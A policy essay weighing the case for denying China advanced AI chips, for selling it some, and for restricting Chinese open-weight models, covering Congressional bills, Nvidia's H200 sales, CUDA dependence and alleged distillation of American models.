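The military version of the claim has less support. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". He and his cosponsors offer no argument for this. Armed forces usually take years to put a new technology into service, so a four-month lag between laboratories may make no difference in the field. The claim is more plausible for cyberattacks,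 where an attacker can use a new model on the day it is ready.

### Four aims, four thresholds

Supporters have different reasons for denying China advanced chips, and each reason implies a different limit on how many chips China should have, even though supporters talk about denial as one policy.

If the aim is to preserve a lead, the ratio between the two countries' total compute is what matters. Suppose the United States has ten times as much as China, the low end of Lin's estimate. Sales that doubled China's stock would cut the ratio to five. Someone with this aim can accept some sales, even of good chips, as long as the American stock grows fast enough. They should care more about how many chips Nvidia sells than about which ones.

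Denying chips to the Chinese military is much harder, because a military can do a lot with a few thousand of them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the promises BIS requires from buyers face "significant verification challenges". Chips can move once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, as a Chinese military company. On this view, the number of chips that can safely be sold to China is close to zero. But denial is also least effective for this aim, because the government can give the military priority for the chips the country already has.

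People who want time for safety work measure the lead they need in months. America's lead over China has to be longer than the delay they want American labs to accept, but it only has to last through the dangerous period, so a temporary ban on chip exports might be enough.

Chips also have some bargaining value, as China showed by lobbying hard for them during the Biden administration. But a president can bargain with chips only if he is free to sell them, and a ban in law takes away that freedom. Most supporters of denial don't want to bargain with them at all, and American governments long held that national security controls were not negotiable. When Trump and Xi met in September, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to put pressure on the president (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

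### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The camp mainly asks Congress to write the limits into law, where BIS can't relax them on its own. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30. It sorted data-center chips into two classes.

The stronger class, "restricted" chips, included anything with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B200. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse every license to sell these to Chinese-headquartered companies. It could have licensed weaker "covered" chips, such as the H200, but only after sending Congress the application and several certifications at least 30 days ahead. Officials would have had to certify, among other things, that American customers would not face shortages, that the sale would not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power, and that the buyer would not support China's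 military, intelligence or surveillance, which seems hard to certify for Tencent.

The bill was also meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to get around the rules. Any data-center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 would have counted as restricted if it reached the performance thresholds BIS already uses, even if it was weaker than the H200. But a new chip as slow as the H20 would still have been eligible for a license, even though its fast memory would have put it in the covered class.

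The bill would have ended existing licenses at once and barred Commerce from issuing new ones until two weeks after the government sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". As part of that strategy, the government would have had to determine whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, as many supporters of sales believe. The bill would also have let American cloud companies that met security standards ship chips to most other countries without a license.

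The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would instead have given Congress 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, as it can with major arms sales. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, but none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto them. The procedure mostly forces an administration to defend its decisions in public.

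By July, Banks had accepted a weaker bill. In Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the ban on the best chips was limited to 18 months, while the April bill had set no time limit. The certifications he listed were also narrower, covering American supply, factory capacity, existing end-use controls and remote access. Banks now said the bill would write President Trump's own policy into law. If the ban took effect at the end of 2026, it would expire around the middle of 2028, some months before Trump's term ends.

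### The MATCH Act

A country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them, so the same lawmakers also want to deny China the machines that make them. In April, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban the sale of certain "chokepoint" machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The most important are immersion lithography systems, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Most of these systems come from the Dutch company ASML. An amendment dropped the proposed ban on machines used for etching at very low temperatures.

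A ban on the whole country would be simpler to enforce than one on particular factories. Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy machines for their older plants and later move them to advanced plants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

The bill would also cut off every facility run by five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The cutoff covers servicing and technical support as well as new equipment, according to the Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts (2026). The ban on servicing may be the harshest part, because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so it would gradually affect the ones already in China.

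A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, at a stage the draft calls the "exhaustion of diplomatic recourse", Commerce would impose the controls anyway through the foreign direct product rule. There is a fair argument for such pressure, since American toolmakers lose business and China loses nothing if a Dutch or Japanese rival fills the order. But the bill would require allies to give up sales of machines less than a year after Washington moved to allow sales of the H200 chip. Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably ask why their companies should lose sales under a policy that the United States applies so unevenly to its own.

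### Through the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, and lawmakers attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In 2025 the Senate attached the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and it was left out of the final bill. The White House also disliked another bill, AI OVERWATCH. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on the president's authority.

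In July 2026 senators moved to add AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, to their version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

Prospects for the chip measures improved in December. Senators from both parties asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three bills before the hearing so that negotiators could include them, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

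The House released the final text of the defense bill, more than 4,000 pages long, on December 8. McGuire described it as a ban on Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also order Commerce to require licenses for remote access, which BIS had already begun to do in November. Putting that requirement into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop. McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but it would still stop the use of American technology in several advanced machines that China can now buy.

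On December 9, The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

### Two objections of principle

Hospitals and translation services can use the same data-center chips as armies, so a ban falls mostly on people who threaten nobody. In July, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang made a related complaint in Washington, telling the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

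Supporters reply that civilian buyers in China can't be separated from military ones. Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, and Chinese law can require them to help the security services. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calling AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports". The Senate bill also excluded chips not meant for data centers, so a ban would not affect consumers' phones or laptops.

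This answer works well for supporters who want to deny chips to China's military, because harm to civilians is then a side effect that nobody knows how to avoid. It is weaker for supporters who want to preserve a general lead in AI, since their target is China's civilian AI industry. They have to argue that the lead justifies the harm, which is hard to do if the lead turns out to be worth little.

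The other objection is that denying China chips provokes the race it is meant to win. This is easy to believe because supporters themselves speak of a race. Banks talks about an "AI arms race", and the Senate bill's Victory Strategy was to include a "framework to win the artificial intelligence race".

Supporters answer that China would race anyway. In January Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that the country's determination to innovate independently would remain "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's chips. He was speaking after three years of American controls, which weakens his statement as evidence. Still, China set up its national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips as a class. The better answer is that a country without enough chips will go more slowly, however much its leaders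 want to race.

Denying China advanced chips addresses the pace of its AI development but not America's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with each other, and a longer lead over China would not make any of them slow down. Supporters who want the lead for safety reasons would need a second law, or at least a firm agreement, on how American labs should use it. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act contained no such provision.

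## The case for selling China some chips

Most supporters of selling chips to China also want the United States to lead in AI. They think the country will stay ahead more easily if Chinese developers build on American technology than if they learn to do without it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

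Supporters of selling China some chips argue that a Chinese developer who starts on Nvidia's chips writes software for them and later finds it expensive to switch. If Washington refuses the sale, they say, the developer buys from Huawei. Huawei then earns the money, and the developer's engineers help it find faults in its software, while Nvidia loses income that it could have spent on designing its next chip. Supporters also argue that because American customers get that next chip first, China can buy an older one and still be behind.

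Huang also worries about which chips open-weight models run on. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". People in many countries download Chinese models. If developers tune those models for Huawei's chips, a data center in the Middle East has a reason to buy Huawei's chips.

Nvidia and its American rival AMD would both profit from these sales. Both lobbied the White House this autumn to take the new chip limits out of the defense bill, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Senator Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang's assurances deserve some caution, since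 he acknowledged only this month that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported. The argument for sales may still be good, and some of its supporters don't sell chips.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose 80 members include chipmakers and AI labs, makes a broader case. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), its senior vice president warned senators in June that foreign producers fill the gap when American companies lose a market. He asked Congress to leave the details of chip controls to BIS. ITI doesn't oppose controls in general, and wants allies to join those on chipmaking equipment.

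### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first tried this policy in July 2025, when it reversed its own block on the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The White House's David Sacks argued that selling a less capable American chip would stop Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself.

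President Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export license applications. Nvidia told investors that August that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. According to Game Industry Library (2025), Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales by November 2025, after taking a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed. The government's 15% share of those sales would be about $7.5 million.

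Huang kept asking for more. In October 2025 he complained that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, and called it a mistake not to have Chinese researchers build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). On December 3 he met Trump and, separately, Republican senators (Fortune, 2025). Less than a week later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

The government found a safer way to collect its quarter of the proceeds by using an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Licensed H200s had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the importer paid a 25% tariff when they entered the country. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes the route. Trump signed the tariff on January 14, the day before BIS began reviewing H200 applications case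 by case.

The money gives the government a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse, though a weak one at this scale. It doesn't make those sales safer. The administration is divided over Nvidia's foreign sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). That division may explain how it could allow the H200 in January and restrict remote access in November.

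### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

The dependence argument rests mostly on software. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software people use to program its chips. It now includes a programming language based on C++, debugging tools, and large libraries of ready-made routines. CUDA programmers write kernels, small programs that the chip runs on thousands of pieces of data at once. Most AI researchers never write a kernel, because they work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls Nvidia's libraries whenever a model multiplies two tables of numbers.

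Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, which PyTorch can call through an adapter. Moving a standard model may take only a few changed lines. Frontier models are harder to move because their developers write their own kernels to save time or memory. Engineers have to rewrite each kernel for a chip with a different internal layout, then check that it gives the same answers, since small rounding differences can add up over a long training run. They also have to tune the code so that the chips don't sit idle waiting for data.

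There is little public evidence on how much harder it is to train models on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training. Huawei's own engineers, who know the chips better than any customer does, had more success. They reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% of the chips' peak speed, somewhat below the 40% or so that a good training run usually reaches.

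For a large company moving its software to new chips, the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the engineering cost. If fifty engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, took six months to do the work, the company would spend $5 million. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $175 million, so the company would recover the cost of moving within a year if the new chips were 3% cheaper. But six months is a long time for a Chinese lab to lose, since estimates of its lag behind the best American models range from about three to eight months.

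Companies that only run models depend less on CUDA than companies that train them. Training teams keep changing their code and must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a team running a finished model can adapt it to a new chip once and then use that version for billions of requests. A fault also interrupts only a few users, not an entire training run. Free software for running models already supports chips from several manufacturers.

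Patel pointed out to Huang that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang replied that "a lot of work has to go into it to change". They can both be right, since a rich lab can do work that a small company may not bother with. Huang compared Nvidia's CUDA software to the x86 designs used in most PCs, whose customers have stayed for decades. Patel countered with Tesla and Apple, which sold plenty of cars and phones in China while Chinese rivals still thrived. CUDA is probably closer to x86, because leaving it means rewriting software, and changing cars or phones usually doesn't. But AI models can now do some of that rewriting, which should make CUDA easier to leave.

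It's less clear how Washington would use China's dependence. It could threaten to stop selling, but that would put only future purchases at risk, because the chips and copies of CUDA already in China would keep working. Carrying out the threat would also push Chinese developers toward Huawei, as would announcing in advance that the aim is to get them addicted. Flynn sees a milder version of this problem among allies, some of whom already fear an American "kill switch". He opposes the Chip Security Act partly because government tracking of chips would worsen that fear.

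### Replacing Huawei's chips or adding to them

Critics say Huang's argument contradicts itself. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that in Huang's account, Nvidia's sales make no difference to how much compute China has but determine whether Chinese developers stay on CUDA. Huang replied to Patel that people take a worse chip when they can't get a better one.

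That answer works if each Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei chip. Suppose Nvidia sells China *S* units of compute, and each unit prevents Huawei from selling *d* units. China's compute then grows by *S* × (1 − *d*). If *d* is 1, Huawei loses as much in sales as Nvidia gains and China gets no extra compute, which is the best case for Huang's argument. If *d* is 0, China gets all *S* units as extra compute and Huawei loses no sales.

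The value of *d* depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. A chip shortage currently looks more likely. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Sellers could hardly ask that much if Huawei had plenty of good chips to spare.

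Beijing can also keep *d* low on purpose. It reportedly wants companies to use their limited H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running models. China would then get American chips for training, where CUDA is hardest to replace, and reserve the easier market of running models for Huawei.

Over several years, *d* should be higher, because Huawei and its suppliers decide how many factories to build based on expected demand. The case for selling is therefore stronger over the long term than for this year's chips. But supporters of denial care most about the next few years.

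### One generation behind, or two

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell came next, and its successor, Vera Rubin, is already in full production, according to NVIDIA (2026). Calling the H200 "a generation behind" therefore now understates its age, though its age is a weak guide to how useful it is.

The table compares it with Blackwell's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has announced a newer series, the 950, but its published speeds imply a lower total processing performance than the 910C's. The figures for the 910C are estimates.

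| | Ascend 910C | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | about 780 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 128 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 3,200 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Asking price for a server in mainland China, October 2026 | No public list price | Over 6 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan |

On these figures, the 910C has 79% of the H200's speed and two-thirds of its bandwidth. Patel's estimate was lower, at a third to a half. McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are five times as powerful as Huawei's best also implies a wider gap than the table suggests, but Nvidia has been selling faster chips than the B200 since 2025.

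A buyer needs about 2.3 H200s to match one B200 in 16-bit calculation, and at rated power those H200s use about 60% more electricity. But they cost about 1.7 million yuan, compared with 2.5 million for the B200 if the Blackwell servers on offer also hold eight chips. A Chinese company with cheap power might well prefer the H200s, and the smuggled B200 also carries a legal risk. Chinese prices vary a lot, however. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a university paid 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards in October, well below the 750,000 yuan per chip implied by the H200 server price.

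Using more chips has limits in training, because the chips also spend time exchanging results, and adding chips doesn't shorten that time. Doubling the chips in a run that spends 10% of its time on exchanges makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Blackwell's advantage over the H200 is also bigger when running models, because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 can't. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast as the H200.

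Huawei has already shown that weaker chips can work in large groups, linking 384 Ascend 910Cs in its CloudMatrix system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, while using almost four times as much electricity. Huang makes the same point when he says that China can "just gang up more chips". He means it as a reason not to deny China chips, but it also weakens the claim that older chips are safe to sell. If China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, restricting the quality of the chips it can buy does little unless the number is restricted too.

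Huang replies that China already has enough compute for the uses people fear, such as automated hacking. China may have enough to train one capable model. But as Patel told him, a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand, and every extra chip helps run more copies.

### What Nvidia actually sold

Chinese demand for the H200 was strong. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026, at about $27,000 each. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), or up to about a million in all.

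Very few of the licensed Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. That is more than China's own output for 2026, which is around 450,000 chips according to Khawam.

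On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 H200s, far fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the estimate of the stock is too high.

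These sales can't have paid for much American research. Flynn notes that about three-quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023 were outside the United States, but that figure covers every foreign country, not just China. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July, about forty times its later H200 sales to China. It returned $26 billion to shareholders in that quarter, so lack of cash wasn't holding back its engineers. The revenue argument is stronger for smaller companies, and would be stronger if the AI boom slowed.

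A chip weaker than the H200 may matter more for both revenue and dependence. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards run CUDA, so they would keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software without any H200s, though three million of them would still provide a lot of compute.

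## The case for restricting open-weight models

Chip controls affect what Chinese developers can train next, but not the models they have already published. "Restricting open-weight models" can mean stopping American developers from publishing weights, so that China can't use them, or stopping Americans from using weights that Chinese developers publish. Washington mostly debated American releases until early 2025, and has since turned to Chinese ones.

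### Keeping American weights from China

When a company trains a model on chips China can't buy and then posts the weights online, China gets much of the benefit of those chips. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for intelligence work. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it in China.

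President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight releases. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on their marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

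Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much blunter bill on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. It would have banned exports of AI technology to China, imports of it from China, and joint research. People in China can download weights posted online, so the export ban could have covered any American open-weight release. The import ban could have made downloading R1 a crime. The bill never came to a vote.

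The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued earlier that month, exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule created a control code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required a license to send them to most countries. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. In practice, the code limited where American labs could store the weights of their best models, and it might not have covered many of those. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 operations to train, below the threshold. BIS dropped the code along with most of the unenforced rule in November 2026.

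By then the proposal had lost its main rationale, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on releasing Ergo would deny China a model weaker than one it already has, and leave foreign customers who want to run their own model with fewer alternatives to Chinese ones. The rationale would apply again if an American lab wanted to publish a model well ahead of Kimi, but the labs with such models make their money by keeping them closed.

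### The comparison with Huawei

The fullest case against using Chinese models is "Beijing's AI Playbook", a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China released on November 20. The committees' two Republican chairmen begin with the House intelligence committee's 2012 warning that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen say the government was also too slow to act on drones from the Chinese company DJI. They want it to act on AI models before companies have built too much on them.

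The committees made five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier, and because no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also help supply the training data.
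4. China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for that dependence.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, because they can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

The fourth finding depends on Beijing's intentions, and the committees offer some evidence for it. China's State Council wants the country's open-source AI to have "international influence", and scholars at a state academy have written about pairing "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had used the same word to describe the effect he hoped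 American technology would have on Chinese developers.

The committees' own case studies show where the comparison with Huawei is weak. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and uses them in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or kept a contract with a Chinese developer. Carriers with Huawei equipment needed Huawei for updates and repairs, but Airbnb already has the weights, and Alibaba can't switch them off. Replacing a model is also faster. The chairmen say it can take months, compared with years for network equipment.

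Supporters of restrictions have a stronger argument when they say that Chinese models are hard to track. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a cell tower, but a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and sell it inside another product without telling the buyer where it came from. The Huawei precedent is therefore a better argument for finding out where Chinese models are used than for expecting their removal to cost another $5 billion.

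The report's twelve recommendations come under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defenses, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them, including systematic testing of Chinese models and bans on their use in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A ban on all private use is not among them.

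### From disclosure to a general ban

#### Disclosure

The mildest option is to require companies to disclose which models they use. In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The House committees would extend disclosure further into the supply chain, with a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", similar to a list of ingredients. Congress is also considering a bill that would publicize the risks of Chinese models, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

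Disclosure tells customers about a risk they may want to avoid, and it lets companies keep using a model if they can defend the choice. But a notice that gave only the model's origin could mislead customers. Airbnb says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved providers in the United States. A notice of origin alone would make it look the same as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. To be useful, the notice would also have to include where the model runs.

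The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on those models. It exempts many open-source models, though not the most powerful ones, and doesn't require developers to label models by country.

#### Government purchasing

Governments have most often restricted their own use, which they can do without telling private companies what to run. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used a 2018 supply chain security law to order federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. DHS dated the order July 24 but published it on October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

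DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. The app collects personal data, DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, and security researchers found serious flaws in the iPhone version. None of this applies to weights that an American contractor runs on its own machines. Yet the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS's only reason for including those is its warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

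The order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. Australia barred it from government devices the same month, and the Czech government barred it from public administration that July.

Several members of Congress want restrictions to cover more developers. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick in July that the Pentagon already bars its contractors from using DeepSeek. He asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of other Chinese models (IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026)). He argued that a ban would also create demand for American alternatives. In October Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican,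 introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese models and software built on them out of the federal government.

The Senate's version of the defense bill named ten developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It also covered "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a listed developer's model by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Without such a clause, a supplier could modify Qwen slightly and sell it under another name. But the clause is hard to apply to distillation, because the resulting model contains none of the original's weights. By the same definition, a Kimi model trained on Claude's answers could count as a derivative of Claude.

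#### Critical infrastructure

The House committees would bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek.

The argument for such a rule is that a failure in a power grid can do far more harm than one in a customer service chatbot, so even a small chance of hidden flaws may not be worth taking. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". A utility doesn't bear all the losses from a blackout, so it may well take more risk than the public would want. Much depends on which uses count as sensitive, because a model that helps control a power station poses a greater risk than one that drafts its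 newsletter.

#### The Entity List

Putting a developer on the Entity List would punish it, but Americans could still use its models because the list restricts only what people send to a company. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone in the United States can download its GLM-5.3 model.

The main harm to a Chinese developer would be losing access to hardware. BIS's January 2026 policy bars listed companies from buying or renting H200s, so Moonshot and DeepSeek could lose access to the best chips Washington is willing to license. This threat is weaker while Beijing keeps most licensed H200s out of the country.

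#### A general ban

Hawley's bill remains the clearest proposal to bar everyone in the United States from using Chinese AI. Zhou notes that no similar ban on weights was in force by October. The closest measures abroad have applied to DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025, for example, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

The Commerce Department might be able to ban Chinese open-weight models without a new law. It has the power to prohibit technology from foreign adversaries, and used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban on Qwen would be harder to enforce, because copies are already on many private machines, whereas Kaspersky depended on sales and daily updates that could be stopped. A ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects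 computer source code, and lawyers could argue that it also protects weights.

Narrower rules may achieve part of the effect of a general ban. Zhou expects American companies that sell to the government or work in regulated industries to reduce their use of Chinese models as a precaution. Few software companies would want to maintain one product for federal customers and another for everyone else.

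### Distillation

American officials also want to restrict Chinese models because of how developers made them. If a Chinese company built a model partly by copying Claude, the model's low price reflects work that Anthropic paid for. A restriction would then look less like protectionism and more like a response to theft.

#### How it works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the developer's own model the student. The developer discards the teacher's poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ*, training lowers the quantity

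L = −Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The more likely the student is to write what the teacher wrote, the lower L becomes. A lab distilling its own model can do better, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the text.

The teacher's most valuable text for training a student model is its reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer. A student trained on this reasoning can imitate the teacher's method, which it would have to work out for itself from final answers alone. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

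Labs legitimately distill their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. But American labs' terms of use forbid customers from using distillation to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China.

#### What the labs and agencies allege

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later it told the House select committee that DeepSeek's employees were still getting around its restrictions by disguising where their requests came from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

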